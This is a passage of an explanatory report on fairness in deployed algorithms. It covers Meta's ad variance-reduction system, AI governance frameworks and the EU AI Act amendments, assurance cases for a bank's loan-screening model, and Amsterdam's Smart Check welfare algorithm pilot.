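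**Adjusting the bids.** Once an advert is running, the system repeats a loop:

1. It uses the noisy totals to work out which groups have received too few impressions.
2. When the advert could appear to a user, one controller for sex and another for race each vote on whether to raise the bid. They receive a numerical summary of the user, which leaves out sex and race, and the direction of each group's imbalance.
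3. If both vote to raise the bid, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed factor. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a second version, lowers it.
4. The auction runs, and the resulting impressions enter the next totals.

Meta's controller is trained only on noisy totals of how many impressions went to underserved and overserved groups. From many such totals, it learns which kinds of user tend to reduce the imbalance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if this succeeds, the effect is the same as if Meta had used sex and race directly. The design limits what Meta records about individuals, but it still has to treat people differently according to their likely group.

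Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions for two weeks on Meta's live system. The version that also lowers bids did better, cutting the share of adverts with a variance above 10 percent by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race. In simulation, the same version had cut it by 92 and 68 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the infrastructure for serving adverts and to auction behaviour that the simulator did not reproduce, so here too, testing one part overstated how well the whole system performed.

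### Targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement's targets specify what share of housing adverts must stay below a given variance. The table compares the final targets with results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance.

| Attribute and maximum variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
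|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but the privacy noise makes the figures for race less exact than they look. For its first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), Guidehouse created artificial adverts and measured them with and without the noise. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent and cut the share of adverts with a variance below 5 percent from 54.2 to 32.9 percent. This is because variance can't be negative, so if an advert's audience matches perfectly, noise in either direction looks like an imbalance. For one advert, 30 measurements of the same impressions ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent.

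On average, then, the noise makes Meta's compliance look worse. Guidehouse's 2024 report identifies two situations in which the noise could make it look better, including when unusually many adverts lie just above a limit, but concludes that neither changed the verdict.

However, the review was narrow. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, note that Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so it had little way to check those totals. It also received no information about costs.

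### What happened to reach and cost

Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying 36 pairs of adverts and labelling one advert in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they used adverts for things other than housing, such as golf and a hair product. In the race test, the variance for all 18 adverts was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it.

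But with the system on, adverts reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0 percent more. For the hair product, whose adverts Meta's algorithms would otherwise show mostly to Black women, both groups being compared lost reach in four of six tests. Critics call this levelling down, because it reduces a gap without helping anyone.

The findings on reach and cost are stronger than the one on variance. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the adverts with the system on, which assumes that the system works. The two adverts in each pair also went to different random audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed. Higher costs do not seem inevitable, because an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

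The system reduced racial skew less for job and credit adverts, which the settlement does not cover. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without the system. They tested only one advert this way, but the result suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where it had no legal target.

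Imana and colleagues also object that the targets count impressions instead of people, so showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The targets also give a small advert the same weight as a huge one. 19 percent of adverts are allowed to exceed the 10 percent limit for race, and in a sample of political adverts on Meta, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of all impressions. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole but do not show that Meta used it.

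Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not account for disability, national origin or combinations of attributes. It could therefore repeat the failure in Dwork and Ilvento's example. Raising bids for women may balance an ad's audience by sex by reaching women whom few other advertisers target, while new mothers still don't see the ad.

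### Present status

Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023). The department's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024. As of November 2025, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* contained no filings after January 2023. These records do not show whether Meta still met the targets when oversight was due to end or has kept the system running since.

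Meta announced the system only for the United States and Canada. In Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann says the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found sex discrimination in how Meta shows job adverts.

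## What frameworks and standards ask for, and how an assurance case answers

The settlement set exact percentages for Meta to meet, but most developers work from general frameworks and standards. These cover many of the same requirements but leave the developer to decide how fair, private or robust a system has to be. Developers then need to justify those decisions to outsiders. One way is to use an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting.

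### Five frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and most of its detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring but not software that detects financial fraud. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for management systems, the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The engineering association IEEE publishes IEEE 7003, which deals only with bias. AEQUITAS, a European research project, offers a "fair-by-design" method, in which developers consider fairness from the start of a project instead of correcting a finished model.

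| Framework | What it requires | Numerical limit | What it provides for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary work to identify, measure and manage risks, including risks to fairness, privacy and security | None. The organisation sets its own risk tolerance | A warning that trade-offs are usual and depend on the setting |
| EU AI Act | By law, risk management, checks for bias, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None. The developer must define thresholds before testing | A duty to consider how the requirements interact and to record trade-offs |
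| ISO/IEC 42001 | A policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement, which an outside auditor can certify | None. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | No specific rule |
| IEEE 7003 | A "bias profile" that records who is affected, whom the data represent, the risks and the test results | None | Little, since it covers only bias |
| AEQUITAS | A questionnaire that legal, social and technical experts refine together | None | An acknowledgement that fairness measures compete, with the choice left to the organisation |

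The AI Act gives the most direct instruction on conflicts between requirements. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer choosing measures against risk must give "due consideration to the effects and possible interaction" of the requirements and achieve "an appropriate balance", which the Act does not define. The instruction covers only the requirements in one section of the Act, and that section has no general privacy requirement because the EU regulates privacy mainly through a separate law. The instruction therefore does not clearly apply when differential privacy makes a model less accurate for a minority.

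AEQUITAS tries to close a gap between two groups of experts. Lawyers and social scientists tend to state broad aims without defining how to measure fairness, while engineers start from a measure and usually work on one phase of development. In its FairBridge questionnaire, an organisation's "business users" answer the questions and make the decisions, which its technical staff carry out. The questions should identify the people the system will affect, but those people don't answer the questionnaire. A companion method, which maps how bias passes through a decision process, does include consulting them.

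### Status in late 2026

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

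Orrick adds that a system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that launched its model in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements as long as it didn't substantially modify the model. This gives the bank a reason to leave the model alone even if new data show that it has become less fair.

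European standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. If a developer follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted, authorities presume that the system complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July 2026 the standards bodies had published a standard for quality management, but their standards on bias and on a "trustworthiness framework" were still drafts. The cover of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the first part of the framework, on logging, went out to members for comment in May.

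CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies, say they will save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if this round of comments is positive, and will deal with the comments in the next version. The European Commission will still review each standard before accepting it, according to its *General FAQ*.

The drafts also divide the subject again, with separate documents listed by Portail Qualité for risk management, bias, data quality and cybersecurity, and parts of the trustworthiness framework on logging, transparency and human oversight. Unless the risk management standard fills the gap, a developer could follow all of them and still have to work out how a remedy for bias affects security. The scope of the bias standard, given in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias that the provider and deployer do not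 want "according to their specification of the AI system". The bank's own specification therefore partly determines which biases it has to treat.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its framework. It is unclear how much of the material on harmful bias would remain. A June 2026 article on AI engineering in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* still cites the 2023 version of the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 also dates from 2023, and a 2025 companion standard sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. The current version of IEEE 7003 dates from 2024.

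### Whether the frameworks integrate the requirements

Two hypothetical banks have applicants from the same two groups as in the earlier example, with base rates of 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Northern Bank chooses equal precision and accepts false positive rates of 20 percent for group A and 5 percent for group B. Southern Bank sets the false positive rate at 10 percent for both groups and accepts unequal precision. Each bank defines its measures in advance, records the trade-off, names a responsible manager and monitors the results. Both could probably satisfy all five frameworks, although an applicant from group A who would repay is twice as likely to be flagged at Northern Bank as at Southern Bank.

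The frameworks bring fairness, privacy and robustness into one process, with shared records and named people in charge, but they leave developers to decide the trade-offs between these requirements.

This is reasonable because any numerical limit presupposes a fairness criterion. Since 1978, US agencies have used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb for hiring, generally treating a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. At Northern Bank, 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B avoid a flag, a ratio of 63 percent. At Southern Bank, the figures are 55 and 76 percent, a ratio of 72 percent. Both banks would fail the four-fifths rule, even though each meets a fairness criterion that serious people defend. Writing the rule into a general AI law would in effect require approximate demographic parity everywhere.

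The drawback is that the organisation that profits from the system also decides what counts as acceptable. The AI Act limits this freedom somewhat. A developer has to define its thresholds before testing, which makes it harder to fit them to the results. Its documentation must include signed test reports and explain why its performance measures are appropriate, so a supervisor can challenge them. Discrimination law may also forbid an outcome that the framework's process allowed. But applicants have no general right to see this documentation, and for credit scoring the developer itself checks the system's compliance before launch.

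### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, the bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. This prohibition protects applicants from misuse of their data, but it can also make discrimination against them harder to detect. The problem does not arise for sex and age, which are protected attributes but not special categories.

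The bank could ask applicants for explicit consent, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also estimate ethnic origin from names and addresses, as Meta does. Such estimates are often wrong for individuals, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can itself count as sensitive.

The AI Act already contained an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The bank may use special categories of data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and it meets six conditions:

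1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The bank applies technical limits on re-use and up-to-date protections, including replacing names with pseudonyms.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the bank documents that access.
4. The bank does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
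6. The bank's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The bank can probably meet the first condition, because synthetic data cannot show whether real applicants in each group repaid their loans. The fourth condition is harder to reconcile with good auditing because, read literally, it prevents an outside auditor from seeing the individual records. The auditor would have to rely on totals from the bank, as Guidehouse relied on totals from Meta.

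The fifth condition could hinder repeated testing. The bank needs group data again whenever it retrains the model, but it may have deleted the data after correcting the previous version. It could argue that correcting bias is a continuing task, so it need not delete the data until the retention period ends. The wording does not settle this, and the bank would be wise to ask its regulator before designing its tests.

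Article 4a permits bias testing but does not always require it. It expressly creates no duty to test for the organisations that the Omnibus added. Developers of high-risk systems, including banks that build their own, will have to examine their data for bias once the postponed requirements apply. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that the article may give companies a clearer route to testing for discrimination in areas such as credit scoring, although they still have to comply with the GDPR.

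Critics fear that the exception will grow. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, warns against using bias detection to make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The EU's data protection authorities were more moderate. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 they recommended keeping the strict necessity test, with a clear scope and strong safeguards. The final text requires strict necessity.

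A separate proposal would change the GDPR. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a new legal ground for processing sensitive data in AI systems when removing the data is not feasible. According to White & Case, the GDPR changes were still being negotiated when the Omnibus took effect. EDRi's objection is stronger against this proposal than against Article 4a, because sensitive data that merely remain in a system do not help anyone detect discrimination.

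### An assurance case for the loan system

Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. The writer of an assurance case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The example below uses invented figures. Its top claim is that version 3 of the bank's loan-screening system meets agreed limits on fairness, privacy and robustness when employees use it to select mortgage applications for review in the bank's home country.

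| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairness:** false positive rates for any two recorded ethnic groups differ by at most two percentage points | The largest gap is 0.8 points, with a margin of error of one point, among 64,000 applicants per group who would repay | A larger gap, a new application form or a marked change in who applies |
| **Privacy:** ε is at most 2, and attackers can barely tell whose records the bank used for training | A privacy calculation that covers training and tuning, and simulated attacks that succeed at most 53 percent of the time in any group | More training on the same records, or a new output such as explanations |
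| **Robustness:** small changes to an application remove at most 5 percent of correct flags, and the true positive rate stays above 70 percent in a recession | Tests on altered applications and on applications from the last recession | A new input field, a new kind of attack or a deeper recession than the one tested |
| **Conflicts resolved:** the other three claims hold for the same version, and accountable people have accepted the trade-offs | Test reports that all carry the same version number, results for rejected designs and a signed decision | Any retraining, a new threshold or a relevant result that the decision-makers did not see |

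Without the claim about conflicts, the case would be little more than the three separate checklists from the earlier example. Suppose the gap in false positive rates was 3.1 points when the engineers first trained the model with an ε of 1, and fell to 0.8 points with an ε of 2. The case should include both results, the name of the person who accepted the weaker privacy guarantee, and the reason. A reader who disagrees can then challenge that decision.

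The fairness claim needs a larger sample than the roughly 16,000 applicants per group calculated earlier. With that many, the bank could measure the gap only to within two points, so even a measured gap of zero would barely support the claim. The example has 64,000 because halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

Uncertainty also accumulates across claims. If each of the four claims has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 percent. A board that sees 95 percent confidence reported for each claim may have much less reason to trust the top claim than it thinks.

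The top claim refers to "agreed limits" instead of calling the system fair. Smola and Smola's result, that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, also applies to assurance cases. This case leaves out sex, combinations of attributes and explainability. It also covers only the flags, so the bank needs another claim about the applications that reviewers finally refuse. To support that claim, reviewers could record their decisions before learning which flagged applicants will get a loan anyway as part of the random sample.

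The AI Act does not require an assurance case, but much of the same evidence would go into the technical documentation that the Act does require. An assurance case must also include an argument for why the evidence justifies the conclusion, whereas the documentation can be a collection of reports.

### Keeping the argument current

The evidence describes the system and its applicants at the time of the tests. Monitoring shows whether the claims are still true, so each condition that would void a claim needs a measurement, a limit and a person who has to act. Each month, for instance, the bank could compare unemployment with the highest level in its recession data. If unemployment rose above that level, the robustness claim would lapse until engineers retested the system.

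Fairness is harder to monitor because the outcomes arrive late. If a good applicant is one who makes every payment for two years, the bank will not know the false positive rate for loans made in January 2028 until 2030. Meanwhile, it can track early signs, such as the share of each group that gets flagged, missed payments in the first six months and how often reviewers overrule the system. Suppose the share of one group that gets flagged rises from 20 to 26 percent while the shares for other groups stay level. The model may have become less accurate for that group, or the group's finances may have worsened, so the rise is a reason to investigate but does not prove unfairness.

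Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the bank tests a fair system for a gap every month at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The bank could use statistical tests designed for repeated checks, or investigate after a single alarm and suspend flagging only if further data confirm the gap.

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including, where relevant, data on its interaction with other AI systems. The Commission was to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but under the Omnibus it only has to publish guidance, with a template, by September 2027. Developers will also have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination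 by the bank's system could qualify.

The Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. A bank could therefore plan for yearly retraining in its first assessment and avoid a new assessment each time it retrains. This is reasonable if the plan includes repeating every test in the assurance case. Otherwise, the evidence could describe a model the bank no longer uses.

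### What trials have found

The Trusted AI Challenge, described in the June 2026 issue of INSIGHT, recently tested engineering methods for justifying reliance on AI. The Systems Engineering Research Center and a US Army weapons laboratory ran it over three semesters with teams from six universities. Each team designed a system to guide troops through a simulated minefield. Drones surveyed the ground, an AI detector and a human expert estimated where the mines were, and robotic vehicles cleared a path.

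The teams could not retrain the detector, which its makers had trained for somewhat different conditions. They had to make the whole system dependable even though the detector was unreliable. A bank that buys its model from a supplier is in much the same position.

The University of Virginia's team, one of the best performers, turned the general aim of trust into measurements, including the share of a vehicle's moves into areas where the detector was right less than half the time and the detector's average predicted accuracy around the vehicle. The team built such measures into its route-planning software, so the software balanced speed against the risk of relying on a bad detector. Purdue's team found that the human expert was the better choice on rocky or swampy ground, and the AI on sandy or wooded ground. The team from Stevens Institute of Technology ran thousands of random scenarios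 and reported that its system was more efficient than humans working alone.

This supports the idea that engineers can translate a vague requirement into claims they can test. It also shows how much a threshold matters, because a claim needs a test that the system could fail. In the placeholder data for the first phase, the detector's accuracy was between 56 and 96 percent everywhere, so every possible route would have had a perfect score on the Virginia team's first measure.

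The challenge provides weaker evidence that such methods make systems more trustworthy. Seven judges scored each team on twelve criteria, such as the use of quantitative methods, but the article does not report the scores. No comparison team worked without these methods, and several of the article's authors come from the competing universities. All twelve criteria were worded positively, so none required the judges to look for reasons to distrust a design. The teams did not have to write assurance cases, and the scenario did not involve fairness or privacy.

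The article also cites an experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed an unreliable robot past clearly marked exits. Loan officers' trust in the screening system would therefore not support any of the four claims.

Evidence from older industries is limited too. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed publications and interviewed practitioners. They learned how people believe assurance cases help, but not whether projects that use them have fewer failures. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments, so a formal structure does not prevent it.

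### Arguing for a decision already made

The most serious criticism is that an organisation may write its assurance case after deciding to go ahead, and look only for evidence that supports the decision. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

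The engineer Nancy Leveson argues more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She recommends that they look for ways it could be unsafe.

A bank could easily make the same mistake without reporting a false figure. Its engineers might measure five fairness criteria, find large gaps on four and build the assurance case around the fifth. By then the bank may have spent two years on the project and announced a launch date, so few employees would want to reopen the choice of criterion.

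Several safeguards address this problem. The bank can fix its criteria and limits before anyone sees the results, and report every test it ran, including those on rejected designs. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and recording the answer to each. For the loan system, one defeater would be that good applicants from a minority have stopped applying because they expect a refusal, so the test data no longer include them. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for the people who operate the equipment to understand.

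Independent reviewers are probably the most important safeguard, but the hardest to arrange. They need enough access to repeat the tests, though Article 4a may restrict that access, and they should not depend on the bank for future work. Before testing, the bank should also write down which results would stop the launch and who has the authority to stop it, because criteria fixed in advance help only if someone enforces them. If nobody can name such a result, the assurance case is unlikely to affect the decision.

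## A full attempt in practice: Amsterdam's welfare screening system

Amsterdam tried to meet many of these requirements in one system, an algorithm called Smart Check that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a fairness criterion, tested for bias, corrected the model, consulted outsiders and ran a pilot. The pilot went badly, and the city stopped the project in November 2023.

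*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists on how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, and the officials returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the journalists had to trust these totals and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

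### What the city wanted

Dutch authorities had a poor record with such systems. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

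In Amsterdam, caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

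The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

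### The recipients' objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop. The council considered treating age as a sign of risk discriminatory, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

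The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. The recipients therefore influenced the design, but not the decision to build the system. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which uses Smart Check as an example, advises officials to be clear from the start about what role citizens will have. Elected city council members had even less influence at this stage because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

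### One model, four comparisons

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model. A flag is wrong if the application did not need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate (wrong flags as a share of those who did not need investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
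| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and one suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The size of the disparity also varies by measure. Non-Dutch applicants were 70 percent worse off by false positive rate but 29 percent worse off by false positive share.

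Dividing each group's false positive share in the table by its false positive rate gives the share that did not need investigating, which is 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates, or the shares that did need investigating, are therefore 47 and 60 percent. With base rates this far apart, the impossibility theorems rule out equality on all measures at once. Such high rates also suggest that the figures come from past investigations, since caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the city's beneficiaries.

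### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because unnecessary investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the share of flags that are wrong, which it saw as measuring the model's efficiency but not its impact on vulnerable groups. Supporters of equal precision, who want that share to be the same for every group, would disagree.

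The city's measure has a practical advantage because officials can calculate it from just the size of each group and the outcomes for flagged people. For the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order, which the city could not establish without investigating them.

However, the false positive share makes the model look better when many people in a group have made errors, because fewer people are left whom it could flag wrongly. With base rates of 47 and 60 percent, equal false positive shares would still mean that, among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants. The gap would be much smaller among ordinary applicants. If 3 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other needed investigating, the difference would be only about 3 percent.

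### Reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022, the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

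The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. A standard version of this technique weights each record so that the outcome is equally common in every group. Suppose 50 of 100 Western records and 70 of 100 non-Western records needed investigating, an overall rate of 60 percent. The 50 Western records that needed investigating get a weight of 1.2 and the 70 non-Western ones get 0.86, so each set counts as 60. The records that did not need investigating get weights of 0.8 and 1.33, so each set counts as 40. The model is then less likely to treat features associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk.

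In testing, reweighting nearly eliminated the difference in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the city had corrected only for nationality and had not checked how full-time parents fared. The first model already wrongly flagged them more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that they were at an even greater disadvantage after reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

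The pilot ran between April and August 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed.

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts could be right if the city meant false positives as a proportion of investigations, as it had in its stated goal. If investigations rose from 100 to 150 and the wrong ones from 55 to 78, the proportion would fall from 55 to 52 percent even though more people were wrongly investigated. Lighthouse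 Reports adds that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same period to compare it with.

### How certain the reversal is

The reliability of the 22 percent difference depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The investigation's articles do not give those numbers for each group, but Lighthouse Reports published them separately as a dataset. The table shows how uncertain the result would be at different error rates, assuming 800 men and 800 women.

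| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Women's risk relative to men's (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (40 people) | 6.1% (49) | 0.81 to 1.83 |
| 10% (80) | 12.2% (98) | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% (160) | 24.4% (195) | 1.01 to 1.47 |

The first two intervals include a ratio of 1, which means equal risk, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference becomes statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants, nearly three times the share that caseworkers used to flag in total. The articles do not give the size of the increase in investigations, so this cannot be ruled out, but wrongly flagging that many people would have been a drastic failure in itself.

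The investigation also compared results across eight demographic characteristics. If a system is fair on all eight and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test shows a significant difference is about one in three. The real chance is lower because the tests overlap (three of them use age limits), but a single surprising gap among eight is still weak evidence of bias.

The apparent reversal between men and women may therefore be noise. The reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is harder to judge, because Lighthouse Reports calls the difference substantial but doesn't give its size in the text. These results fit the city's description of its analysis as inconclusive better than the common summary that the bias had flipped. The pilot showed that the city could not rule out discrimination.

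Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total to between 6,400 and 8,000 applications. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 22 percent, the city would need about 6,400 applications if the model wrongly flags 10 percent of men, but nearly 14,000 if it wrongly flags 5 percent. The city could have calculated this before the pilot and known that a few months would probably not be enough to detect such a difference.

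### What might have gone wrong

The increase in investigations is the easiest result to explain. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which it had labelled as justified, a far higher proportion than among all applications. Suppose investigation was justified in half the training records but is justified in only 3 percent of real applications, and the features are equally informative in both. For an applicant with a score of 0.56, the odds that investigation is justified are then (0.56/0.44) × (0.03/0.97), or about 0.04, a probability of about 4 percent. The city would have been investigating people who were very probably entitled to their benefits. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have fixed this problem.

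A low threshold does not explain why different groups were disadvantaged, because the first model learned from the same records and erred in the opposite direction. The labels might help to explain it, since the city admitted that deciding whether a case was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgment. If staff were quicker to find an investigation justified when the applicant was foreign, they would record fewer wrong flags for foreigners, and Dutch applicants would seem disadvantaged. The same prejudice could have produced the apparent bias against Dutch nationals in the caseworkers' own decisions. But it would also have affected the earlier test, which found the opposite, so it explains the reversal only if the staff or their standards changed in between. They may have changed, because the earlier reinvestigations had no consequences and those in the pilot did.

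The applicants may have changed as well. The earlier test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, more than a year before most of the pilot. Reweighting corrects for the relationship between nationality and outcomes in the training data. If that relationship was weaker among the new applicants, the correction would have been too strong and could have disadvantaged Dutch applicants. The city could check this by comparing the 15 features and the outcomes across the two periods. A change in applicants would explain the result for women less directly, because the city did not reweight by sex.

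Small numbers are the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions, and they would also make the other explanations harder to test. With so few wrong flags, the city could not have determined whether the cause was a biased label or a changed population.

### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports compares the conflict between fairness criteria to whack-a-mole, saying that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another. This claim is too strong, because the theorems allow bias to fall by every definition at once.

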